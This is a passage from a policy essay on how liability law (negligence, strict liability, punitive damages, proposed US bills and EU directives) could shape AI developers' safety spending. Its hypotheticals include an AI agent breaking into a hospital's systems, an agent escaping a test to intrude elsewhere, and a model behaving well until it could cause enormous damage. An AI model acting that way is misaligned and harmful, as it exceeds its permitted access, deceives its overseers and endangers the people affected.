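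Economic models of AI companies give similar results. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, describes a developer that sells an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. The developer's spending on safety helps all of them, but it recovers only part of that benefit through fees, so it may spend less than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole. Tsoy also finds that strict safety requirements would reduce profits and might slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market. The analysis covers everyday errors, like bad advice about a cancelled booking, but not catastrophes. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) finds that when outsiders bear part of the loss from security breaches, companies tend to deploy more AI than is best for society.

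These conclusions rest on assumptions, but there is some evidence about how companies behave. According to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of research, employees who want money for responsible-AI work often get it by warning managers about regulation. The review mostly concerns regulation rather than lawsuits, but it suggests that some precautions don't get funded unless someone outside the company threatens consequences.

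### Which case is typical

Most real releases combine features of both examples. Suppose a model would earn its developer $80 million and provide $300 million in benefits to others. Suppose it also carries the 2 percent chance of a $10 billion harm, which the $50 million precaution would halve. The table is based on the assumptions that courts make no mistakes and that the developer could pay the damages.

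| Rule | What the developer does | Developer's expected gain | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Releases without the precaution | $80 million | $180 million |
| Negligence | Buys the precaution and releases | $30 million | $230 million |
| Strict liability | Withholds the model | Nothing | Nothing |

A negligence rule gives the best result here, because the developer has to buy the precaution but doesn't have to pay for the harm that remains. That would change if other people gained only $50 million from the model. Society would then lose $20 million from the release even with the precaution, but a developer under a negligence rule would still release the model because it would make $30 million. Strict liability would give the best result in that case, because it would keep the model off the market.

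Which rule is best therefore depends on how much of the benefit goes to people other than the developer, how likely the harm is, what the available precautions would achieve, and how well courts can judge them. The probability of harm is the hardest to find out, because nobody can currently measure the difference between a 2 percent and a 0.2 percent chance of a disaster that has never happened. At the lower figure, if the precaution cut the chance of disaster from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent, it would save only $10 million on average and wouldn't be worth buying. Many disagreements about liability and innovation are disagreements about this probability.

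The effect on society also depends on what happens after a developer decides not to release a model. If the developer spends four months fixing the model and then releases it, society loses four months of benefits rather than the whole $280 million. If a less careful competitor releases a similar model the next week, society keeps most of the benefit but may suffer more harm.

For the most dangerous systems, slowing releases may be the purpose of liability. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two companies racing to build artificial general intelligence. A catastrophe would hurt both no matter which caused it, so the risk gives neither a reason to let the other go first. The paper proposes that the leader post money before release and get it back only after a safe deployment. The leader would then wait until the system was worth more before releasing it.

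### What studies of other industries found

The evidence that liability reduces innovation overall is weak. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared manufacturing companies and found that at low to moderate levels of liability cost, companies with higher costs did more research. At the average level in their sample, liability was associated with 15 percent higher research intensity, which is usually measured as research spending relative to sales. At very high levels, higher costs were associated with less research. Companies may respond to lawsuits by designing safer products, which would explain why the link was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing methods. But companies that invent a lot may also sell newer, riskier products and pay more for insurance as a result, so the comparison can't establish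 that liability caused the extra research.

Changes in the law are a better test of whether liability slows innovation. In a 2017 study, Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that when states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits, patenting of medical devices fell. Doctors who fear lawsuits want devices that prevent injuries, and the changes apparently reduced that demand. Rose-Ackerman (1994), in *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, had called the effect of accident law on innovation "inconclusive", despite many convincing anecdotes.

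The best evidence on the other side also comes from Galasso and Luo. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw-joint implants, went bankrupt after widespread problems with its products. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and could afford to pay. Other suppliers feared the same treatment, and many stopped selling materials to makers of all kinds of implants. Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants, the products at the center of the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36 percent relative to other devices. It also fell at American firms relative to foreign ones, which could buy from foreign suppliers more easily. The loss of supplies was therefore probably an important cause.

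In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants and their materials were not defective. Implant patenting returned to its old level relative to other devices within about five years, though Galasso and Luo don't claim to prove that the law caused the recovery. They estimate that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, without fully subtracting the benefits of fewer failures.

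Galasso and Luo say the same thing could happen in AI. Like DuPont, a frontier developer sells a general-purpose input to many smaller companies. If lawsuits over medical chatbots cost the developer more than its medical customers paid, it could forbid medical uses, and start-ups making medical products would lose their supplier. The developer's own research might hardly suffer. DuPont's patenting in polymers didn't fall relative to its patenting in other chemicals, presumably because implants were a small part of the market.

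However, DuPont knew little about implants, while a frontier developer trains its model to behave in particular ways and can often watch how customers use it. The 1998 law is a good precedent for protecting a developer if a customer made its sound model dangerous, but not if the developer skipped a test of its own model, because the law doesn't protect suppliers of defective materials.

A later study of lawsuits themselves found a narrower effect. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020, when 16 of them faced a total of 37 mass litigations. During a litigation, which typically lasted about seven years, the defendants introduced about 40 percent fewer new products in the affected category. Their competitors in that category also slowed down, but by less. Introductions recovered after the litigation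 ended, and neither patenting nor introductions in other product categories declined. Devices introduced after a litigation also had fewer and less severe reported problems than earlier ones. Seven years is a long time in AI, so even a temporary slowdown could cause a developer to lose its place in the market.

### The aircraft law of 1994

Advocates of limited liability often cite small aircraft. American manufacturers sold at least 15,000 a year in the 1970s, and sales fell to about a tenth of that in the early 1980s. Marginal Revolution's *Why Don't We Have Flying Cars?* (2024) attributes the drop to a large increase in liability and ever-increasing federal regulation. Because aircraft last for decades, people could sue a company over planes it had built in the 1930s.

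The US *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994* barred most suits against the makers of small aircraft more than 18 years old. Cessna and Beech, which had left the business over liability, soon started making small planes again, and total production rose substantially. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003 and estimated that the chance of an accident fell by about 11 percent once owners could no longer sue. The published version put the reduction at 13.6 percent, according to Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). Pilots flew less at night and filed more flight plans, and owners retired more of their old planes.

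This result doesn't mean that immunity makes manufacturers careful. The manufacturers had designed these planes at least 18 years earlier and could do little to change them, which is why Helland and Tabarrok could isolate the behavior of pilots and owners. Manufacturers also remained liable for newer planes, so they still had a reason to design those well.

The 1994 law worked as it did because pilots could prevent many accidents and were likely to die in the ones they didn't prevent. A person who asks a model for help with a biological weapon wants the harm to happen, and the victims of an epidemic have no comparable way to protect themselves. Congress seems to have recognized this difference. The law still lets people who were not aboard the aircraft sue, such as someone whose house it hit. It also denies protection to a manufacturer that knowingly misled the Federal Aviation Administration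 about information relevant to the accident. A similar law for AI would leave the developer fully exposed to claims by strangers, which matter most in a catastrophe.

None of these industries has produced anything like a $10 billion accident involving strangers, so the studies are not conclusive evidence of how liability for AI catastrophes would affect developers. They are more relevant to lawsuits over everyday products, such as a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. Patents are also a doubtful measure of progress in AI, since developers keep many of their methods secret.

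### Studies of data and AI rules

Research on regulation published since 2025 gives mixed results. The European Union's GDPR privacy law took effect in May 2018 and applies to companies of almost every size. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) summarizes a study by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin, Mario Leccese and Liad Wagman of 97,717 investments between 2014 and 2019. After the law took effect, the number of European deals led by American investors fell by 21 percent relative to American deals. Deals led by European investors did not fall by a statistically significant amount. New companies that had never raised money were affected most, and the American withdrawal eased over time. A newer version of the paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, compares industries that depend more on data with those that depend less, and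 finds a 19.2 percent relative decline in funding rounds with American investors but no European investors.

Tomić and Dragičević (2026) are more optimistic in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* They examined 4.7 million European patent applications and found no absolute fall in European patenting after the GDPR, the EU's package of climate laws or its AI Act. Patents on core AI methods grew by 98 percent in the EU and 79 percent in the United States. But for AI, they compared 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act, with the previous five years. The EU didn't adopt the act until 2024, so these figures provide almost no evidence about the cost of complying with it.

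Tomić and Dragičević's result for privacy technology depends on which patents they count. European patents grew 25 percentage points less than American ones after the GDPR, but among patents with inventors or applicants in several countries, which tend to be more valuable, Europe's grew 27 points more. The law may have discouraged minor inventions more than important ones. Europe also spent heavily on AI and computer chips over the same period, and they acknowledge that they can't separate the AI Act's effect from that of the spending.

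Semafor's *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* describes a survey that shows more directly how rules affect small technology companies. A third of the European developers surveyed had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, while 60 percent had not. Whether that was a loss depends on whether the features were safe, which is hard to learn from the people who built them.

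Total AI investment is a poor measure of how start-ups are doing, because very large deals made up about 73 percent of global AI investment by value, according to *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026). A few such deals could keep the total high even if funding fell for hundreds of small companies.

A person can accept the evidence against lawsuits and still favor regulation. Viscusi (1991), in *Product and Occupational Liability*, thought that courts had become too ambitious in judging product designs and that regulatory agencies were better suited to the task, which would make unpredictable liability a reason for more oversight.

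### Whether the rules reach start-ups

The claim that safety rules would crush start-ups starts from a sound point: fixed costs take a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If complying with a law costs $2 million a year, that is 10 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 million and 0.02 percent for one that takes in $10 billion. In 2024 Fei-Fei Li said that SB 1047 would harm smaller developers "already at a disadvantage to today's tech giants" (Brice, 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*).

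But legislators have written the main frontier AI laws to exclude small companies. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. California's SB 53 applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and its heaviest duties apply only to those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) explains that New York has amended its RAISE Act to use the same revenue figure. A company with $20 million in revenue doesn't have to write a safety framework under SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

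Few start-ups could reach the computing threshold. An advanced AI chip common in 2024 performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 10^26 operations would take about 70 million hours of chip time. At $2 an hour, that would cost roughly $140 million. But if the price of computing halved every two years, the same training would cost $35 million four years later, and a threshold that once covered a handful of companies could cover dozens. A revenue threshold is steadier, but it exempts a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing.

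The start-up argument is more convincing against other laws. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, from the start-up lobbying group Engine, notes that Georgia's chatbot bill, SB 540, covers chatbots embedded in other companies' platforms with no exemption. Accident law has no size threshold either. A company with ten employees can face the same negligence suit as Google and pay about as much for lawyers.

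Rules for large developers can also affect small firms indirectly, through the supplies they buy. In the implant study, patenting fell by between 18 and 38 percent across companies grouped by size, and it fell least among the six largest patent holders. Those companies could afford to insure their suppliers or find materials abroad. A start-up that builds on a frontier model would similarly be hurt if the developer raised its prices or banned a risky use.

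Still, a company's size makes no difference to the person it injures. If a legislature wants more AI start-ups, it can subsidize their testing or insurance with public money. An exemption from liability would help them too, but it would leave the people they injure to bear the losses. It would also favor start-ups that take more risks over those that spend money on safety.

### Why open weights are the hard case

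People worry most about the indirect effect with open-weight models, which many start-ups and university researchers use because they can run and alter them without a large developer's permission. Anyone who downloads a model's parameters can also remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the copies back, repair them or see what people do with them.

Suppose that three months after a model's release, researchers discover that it helps criminals do $10 million of damage a month. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can fix the model or shut it off, and the damage stops at about $30 million. If it has published the parameters, flawed copies may stay in use for three years and do $360 million of damage. The developer would face claims for years after release, as aircraft makers did, but it couldn't send out a safety notice because it wouldn't know who had copies.

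Both sides of the earlier arithmetic apply especially strongly to open-weight models. A developer that gives a model away earns little from it, so nearly all the benefit goes to others, and even modest liability could lead the developer to stop. But the developer also can't fix mistakes after release, so testing beforehand matters more than it does for a closed model. Immunity would preserve the benefits but remove one reason to run those tests. Strict liability might stop all companies within reach of American courts from publishing the most capable models.

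Negligence law offers a reasonable middle course, because a court would ask how much danger the release added to what was already available. If criminals could have used three equally capable free models, the victims would struggle to prove that the harm would not have happened without this one. If the model was the first that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, a careful developer would have tested for that ability and, having found it, might have kept the parameters private. Courts would still have to decide how much a developer should have foreseen about what strangers would do to its model, and there are hardly any precedents, so a small developer might reasonably be unwilling to risk being the first one sued.

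Some of the benefits of publishing models don't require publishing the most capable ones. *Position* (2025) proposes that laboratories release a small open version alongside each frontier model. Outside researchers could study the small version to find flaws and safety techniques, then apply what they learned to the large one. This would help researchers more than start-ups, which often need the full model's abilities for their products. Studying the small version also wouldn't reveal dangers that appear only in larger models.

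### Regulatory capture

Some critics think the purpose of the rules is to harm small firms. Regulatory capture is the use of regulation to serve the industry it is meant to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies often seek regulation to keep out competitors. At a 2023 Senate hearing, Sam Altman proposed a new agency to license the most capable models, which would have benefited a company that expected to get a license. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

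There is some evidence that established companies can gain from AI rules. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), published by the International Monetary Fund, studied share prices around the announcement of the EU's AI Act in April 2021. Companies that combined a deep presence in Europe with rapid AI hiring earned higher returns. Investors seem to have expected experience with European regulation to help these companies deal with the new rules. But neither company size nor lobbying explained the gain, and the gain doesn't show that these companies sought the law.

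The lobbying record doesn't fit very well with the charge that the largest developers want safety bills as a barrier to competitors. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, and OpenAI suggested that companies would leave California if it passed. Brice reports that various AI start-ups supported the bill, along with a co-founder of the software company Notion. The charge fits Anthropic better, since it has endorsed several safety bills, but those bills would mainly bind Anthropic and a few rivals of similar or greater size.

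The risk of capture also depends on the type of rule. A licensing agency could turn away a newcomer or delay it for a year, and officials might rely on the established companies for technical advice. A duty to publish a safety framework gives nobody the power to refuse entry, and a revenue threshold postpones the main costs until a newcomer is large. Someone worried about capture therefore has good reason to oppose licensing but less reason to oppose disclosure or liability.

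Companies can also use their influence to weaken rules, which can hurt small competitors too. SB 3444, which its sponsor called an initiative of OpenAI, offered immunity only for frontier models. The largest developers could have qualified for protection after a disaster, while a start-up whose cheaper model contributed to the same kind of disaster would have remained liable for its carelessness.

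## Strict liability, the safety advocates' alternative

Many safety advocates think ordinary negligence law is too lenient on frontier developers and want strict liability, which would make even careful developers pay for harm. The idea was gaining support by October 2026, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was arguing for existing law over new rules when he told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). His remark sounds close to strict liability, but existing law usually requires victims to prove carelessness or a defect.

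### What negligence law might miss

One argument for strict liability is about evidence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that "victims can't prove what they can't see", because the important decisions about safety happen inside a few laboratories. This overstates the problem a little, since plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question employees under oath if a judge lets the suit proceed. But if nobody ran a test, there are no results to demand, and the plaintiffs would still need an expert to testify that a careful developer would have run it. Eastland reports that few precedents indicate how careful AI companies have to be.

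*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) responds to Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, who thinks it is too early to rely on accident law because the norms of AI development are still forming. If Frazier is right about the norms, courts will struggle to decide what reasonable care requires. That difficulty can support strict liability, under which courts wouldn't have to decide this.

Victims would still have to prove causation. If a terrorist consulted three models and a textbook, victims would need the developers' logs to show which model's help was decisive. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) recommends that developers document their work much more fully, citing experience in nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity. Better records would help victims under either rule and help careful developers defend themselves.

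Another argument is that courts in negligence cases mostly examine how a company did something and rarely whether it should have done it at all. As Steven Shavell explained in 1980, a careful company therefore has no financial reason to do less of a dangerous activity. That is why one developer in the previous section could release a model that left society $20 million worse off, a release that strict liability would have prevented. A court would be unlikely to call the release itself negligent, because to decide that it would have to add up what every user gained from the model.

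### Whether frontier AI resembles blasting

American courts already impose strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, and safety advocates say that developing frontier AI is one of them. To decide whether an activity qualifies, courts usually weigh six factors from a 1977 summary of accident law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers. The factors are the degree of risk, the likely severity of the harm, whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk, whether the activity is common, whether it suits its location, and how its value to the community compares with its danger.

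The severity of the possible harm supports the advocates' case. The degree of risk is harder to judge than it is for blasting, which regularly damages buildings, because no frontier model has yet caused mass deaths. Location hardly matters for software that people can use anywhere.

The case for strict liability is stronger when reasonable care can't eliminate the risk. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to impose strict liability on the company that shipped it, because careful handling would have prevented the leak and negligence law could deal with carelessness. The developer in the hospital example, which skipped a common test, resembles the careless handlers in that case. The comparison with blasting is much better if a developer runs every sensible test and its agent still breaks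 into the hospital. This could happen, because nobody can currently guarantee that a frontier model will behave well in every situation.

Whether the activity is common is also debatable. Few companies train frontier models, but hundreds of millions of people use them. Under the institute's 2010 revision of the criteria, distributing gas can count as common even if only one company does it, because gas mains run all over town. A developer's lawyer could argue the same about AI. The revision also drops the community's interest from the test, but many courts still consider it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

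Courts have also differed on whether strict liability applies when someone else's deliberate crime causes the harm. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up a store of explosives near Anchorage to hide an earlier theft, damaging buildings up to two miles away. Alaska's highest court still imposed strict liability on the companies responsible for the store. But in *Perkins v. F.I.E. Corp.* (1985), a federal appeals court refused to treat selling handguns as abnormally dangerous, since the injuries came from what other people did with the guns. A developer whose model escapes or is stolen is more like the explosives companies, while one whose customer misuses a model is more like the handgun sellers. A judge could reasonably rule either way on frontier AI as a whole, so advocates have asked legislatures to decide.

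### When a developer can't pay

Strict liability doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion runs a 0.1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can pay at most $20 billion, so its expected payment is $20 million, or 2 percent of the expected harm. A $100 million safeguard that halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $500 million but the developer's expected payment by only $10 million, so the developer would lose money by installing it.

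Strict liability can even do worse than negligence here, as Shavell showed in 1986. Suppose the same safeguard cost only $15 million. Under an accurate negligence rule, a developer that installs it spends $15 million and owes nothing after a disaster, while one that skips it expects to pay $20 million, so the developer installs it. Under strict liability, a developer that installs it would still expect to pay $10 million in damages, for a total of $25 million. That is more than the $20 million it would expect to pay without the safeguard, so it skips it.

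A richer company has more to lose, and one worth $1 trillion could in theory pay for the whole loss, but its shares would probably collapse after a disaster of that size. Compulsory insurance is one possible answer, if insurers can price the risk.

Gabriel Weil, now a law professor at the University of Houston, proposed another in a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. He would have courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that the developer can afford to pay for. The award would cover the risk of a related catastrophe that the developer took when it released the model:

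extra damages = (expected catastrophic harm − expected payment for it) ÷ probability of the smaller accident

In the example, the missing amount is $980 million. If a smaller related accident has a 10 percent chance of happening, the extra damages have to be $9.8 billion per case, since a tenth of that is $980 million. The developer then expects to pay the full $1 billion before any catastrophe happens, so both safeguards become worth buying.

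A developer worth $20 billion could pay the extra damages in full only if the chance of the smaller accident were at least 4.9 percent. At a 1 percent chance, the extra damages would be $98 billion, almost five times what the developer is worth.

### Objections to the extra damages

The award would be a form of punitive damages, which the Constitution limits. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation will be lawful. If the smaller accident did $50 million of damage, Weil's award would be 196 times the compensation. An award of nine times the compensation would be $450 million, and a 10 percent chance of paying it adds only $45 million to the developer's expected payment. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also barred juries from punishing a defendant for injuring people who aren't part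 of the lawsuit, which would include the victims of a hypothetical catastrophe.

Weil could argue that his damages charge a company for a risk it took rather than punish it. The Court hasn't ruled on an award like that. A legislature might also have the state collect the money as a civil penalty, although the Constitution bars excessive fines as well. Under current law, many states allow punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil would remove.

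Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. If the chance were 0.01 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the correct award would fall from $9.8 billion to $980 million, and honest experts could easily disagree by that much. Negligence law requires a probability too, but a jury only has to decide whether a precaution was worth its cost, and a very rough estimate is often enough for that. In Weil's calculation, an error in the probability changes the damages in proportion.

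The proposal also assumes that smaller accidents are evidence about the risk of larger ones. That is plausible for an agent that escapes from a test and breaks into one company's systems, since the same weakness might later let it into a power grid. But a chatbot's invented refund policy is probably very weak evidence about the risk of a pandemic. Some catastrophes may have no smaller version. If a model behaved well until it could do enormous damage, its developer would expect few lawsuits before then, and the extra damages would hardly affect the developer's decisions.

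Even where the accidents are related, courts would have to keep recalculating the award. Suppose the developer found a way to prevent half of the smaller accidents without making the catastrophe any less likely. If courts still awarded $9.8 billion per case, the developer would save $490 million in expected damages despite posing the same risk of catastrophe. Courts would have to notice this and double the award to $19.6 billion.

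### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The most detailed proposal for strict liability is the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, July 24, 2026), a bill offered to state legislatures. It would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, so judges would no longer have to apply the criteria for that category themselves. A developer would pay for "catastrophic harm" regardless of fault, and couldn't defend itself by showing that its model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

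Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, substantial injury to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage. In the hospital example, a careful developer that caused 120 deaths would owe $600 million. For 90 deaths, it would probably owe nothing unless the shutdown counted as a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The threshold has the opposite effect from the one in Illinois's SB 3444, which would have excused a careless developer once there were enough victims.

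The bill is broader than its title suggests, because it lets victims count deaths from all of a developer's models over twelve months. A company with hundreds of millions of users might reach 100 deaths through unrelated cases, such as bad medical advice given to individual patients. The hundredth death would then change the liability rule for the first 99 as well. Someone who supports strict liability for engineered pandemics might not want it for these cases. The bill could easily limit the count to deaths with a common cause.

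All frontier developers that contributed to a harmful model would be jointly and severally liable, so victims could collect the whole amount from any of them. The contributors could include a developer whose model was "distilled", meaning that a competitor trained its own model on the outputs, unless the connection was too remote. A developer that publishes a model's weights would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those involving modified versions. The bill has no such time limit or foreseeability requirement for closed models. Open-weight developers may not benefit from the difference, because the general rule also seems to apply to them.

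Customers, users, cloud providers and universities would be exempt from the new liability unless they were affiliated with the developer, but victims could still sue them under other laws. The bill would cancel contracts that make customers cover a developer's liability, as well as terms of service that force victims into arbitration. A state attorney general could seek up to $5 million per violation, with no limit in cases involving critical infrastructure. Victims would have six years to sue after discovering an injury.

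These clauses lend some support to Kahn's warning that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that has to pay for the harm caused by every customer's carelessness, and can't pass the cost on by contract, may prefer to control how people use the model. For example, it could stop selling to a medical start-up and open its own medical service. Kahn also warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI and might not work at all.

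The bill's worst omission is that it does nothing about companies that can't pay. Its opening findings describe harms too large for any victim or customer to absorb or insure against, but the bill doesn't require developers to hold insurance or reserves, and it provides no extra damages for smaller accidents. Joint liability helps only if another developer that can pay contributed to the model. In the $1 trillion example, the developer's expected payment would still be $20 million. The bill preserves ordinary negligence claims, but they wouldn't restore the incentive to buy the $15 million safeguard, since the developer would lose everything it had after a catastrophe whether or not it had been careful.

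A companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), deals with less extreme cases. It would designate frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. The reason, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), is that courts are unsure whether models count as products, and developers take advantage of the uncertainty.

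### Trahan's draft and the state bills

Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of her Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026. Stanciuc reports that the draft would make developers liable for harm done by AI agents even if the developers had taken reasonable care. That goes further than the bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy, which would let a developer defend itself by showing that it had installed reasonable safeguards.

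Such a law would fill a gap that Weil has described, in which an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". This is true when neither the developer nor the customer was negligent, because the agent itself can't be sued. If either was negligent, the victims may already have a claim.

A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped with, S 358, uses the same comparison between an agent and a person. Senator Victoria Gu introduced it in 2025. It would make developers liable to non-users if a model did something that would be negligent or criminal for a person. It is aimed at conduct that the user neither intended nor could reasonably have expected. A court would judge the model's behaviour without needing to know what tests the developer had run. The comparison works well for the hospital break-in, because any jury can understand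 why a repairman shouldn't enter other people's networks. It is less useful when a model does something no person could do, such as answering a million questions in an hour with the same small error.

The Rhode Island approach requires no minimum number of deaths, so it would cover a single injured bystander. It would probably not help the victims of a terrorist who used a model to make a pathogen, since the user intended the harm. The Future of Life Institute's bill would cover those victims if enough people died. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm* reports that one approach under consideration in New York is to treat AI systems as products.

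### The AI LEAD Act

Durbin and Hawley's AI LEAD Act contains a weaker form of strict liability. It would create a federal right to sue developers over negligent design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises, and defective and unreasonably dangerous products. In the last case, a developer could be liable despite having taken "all possible care", as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains. But the victim would have to prove that the product was defective, which the Future of Life Institute's bill doesn't require.

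The Act would make that easier because, according to PolicyRisk, it treats violations of safety laws as defects and lets a jury infer a defect from some kinds of incident. The parties could still dispute when a defect arose. The strict claim covers defects present at deployment, but UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* points out that a chatbot that was safe at launch may become harmful later as it takes in new data.

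Customers that deploy AI systems could be liable for misusing them or modifying them without permission. But a customer could ask the court to be dismissed from the case if the developer was available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). This clause modestly addresses the judgment-proof problem, because the customer stays in the case if the developer is bankrupt, but it would help far more with a $50 million accident than with a $1 trillion one.

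The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* explains that the bill would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even if the harm happened before then. Compensating earlier victims may be fair, but the threat of damages can't change decisions developers have already made. The bill would also bar foreign developers from deploying AI systems in the United States until they named an agent there to receive lawsuits.

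The closest thing to an industry reply comes from Drug & Device Law Blog (2025), written by lawyers who defend manufacturers. It objected that the bill's findings probably alluded to chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet decided liability, and that the bill borrows familiar doctrines but changes them in important ways. The objection about the findings is fair, since an allegation isn't evidence. But Congress can decide who should pay for a harm before a court has found anyone liable for it, and waiting would leave the first victims under the old rules.

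The table compares the bills in the hospital example, assuming the developer was careful, the customer couldn't have expected the break-in, and damages were again $5 million per death.

| Proposal | What the families must show about the developer or its model | 120 deaths | 90 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's catastrophic harm bill | The model caused catastrophic harm | $600 million | Probably nothing |
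| CLAIM Act draft | The developer's agent caused the harm | Probably $600 million | Probably $450 million |
| Rhode Island's S 358 | The agent did what would be wrongful for a person | Probably $600 million | Probably $450 million |
| AI LEAD Act | The agent was defective | $600 million if defective | $450 million if defective |

### Liability bills after the 2026 election

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and plan to pursue AI legislation when they take control in January. Their proposals would require independent testing of advanced systems and strengthen consumer protections, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report. The article adds that lawmakers "may" also clarify when AI companies are responsible for harm. The report named no specific bill. Liability therefore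 looks like a lower priority than testing, and the plan does not commit the party to strict liability.

Trahan is well placed to advance her draft because she sits on the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On the day she released it, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks, as Law360 reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The AI LEAD Act had gained two more cosponsors by March 2026, the Democrat Peter Welch and the independent Angus King. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and another senator will have to reintroduce it because Durbin is retiring.

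Any such bill would still need Republican votes to pass the Senate under its usual 60-vote rule, and President Trump could veto it. A veto would be somewhat hard to reconcile with his administration's praise for liability as an alternative to regulation, but he could argue that existing law is sufficient and that a new liability statute is just another AI rule.

### Two European directives

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. Victims would still have had to establish fault, so the directive would not have imposed strict liability. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect an agreement, and it did so later that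 year.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive remains in place, and member states have until December 9, 2026, to put it into national law. It applies to products that companies place on the market after that date. It expressly covers software, including AI, so European victims won't have to argue that a model is a product. They must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect or causal link that is likely but excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity. These rules answer much of the Future of Life Institute's complaint about evidence without making developers pay for harm from models that weren't defective.

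The directive lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of personal data. Businesses can't recover their own losses under it. If the hospital break-in happened in Europe, the patients' families could sue under the directive, but the hospital group would need another legal basis to claim for its ruined equipment. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside commercial activity.

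A European developer can defend itself by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, though member states may restrict this defense. The defense wouldn't protect a developer that skipped a test most of its competitors ran, but it might protect one whose model passed every known test and then did something nobody had seen before. Strict liability would matter most in the latter case.

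## The argument that catastrophic losses are too large to insure

Strict liability achieves little when a developer can't pay what it owes. Some people conclude that the law should cap the amount, as it has for the American nuclear industry since 1957. They argue that an AI catastrophe could cost more than any company owns and any insurer would cover, and that without a cap, cautious companies would abandon useful work for fear of ruin, while less cautious ones would go bankrupt after a disaster and leave most victims unpaid.

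Fear of ruin has had little visible effect on frontier AI developers, who have trained ever more capable models with no limit on what they might owe. Electric utilities, by contrast, refused to invest in nuclear reactors until insurance limited their possible losses, according to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

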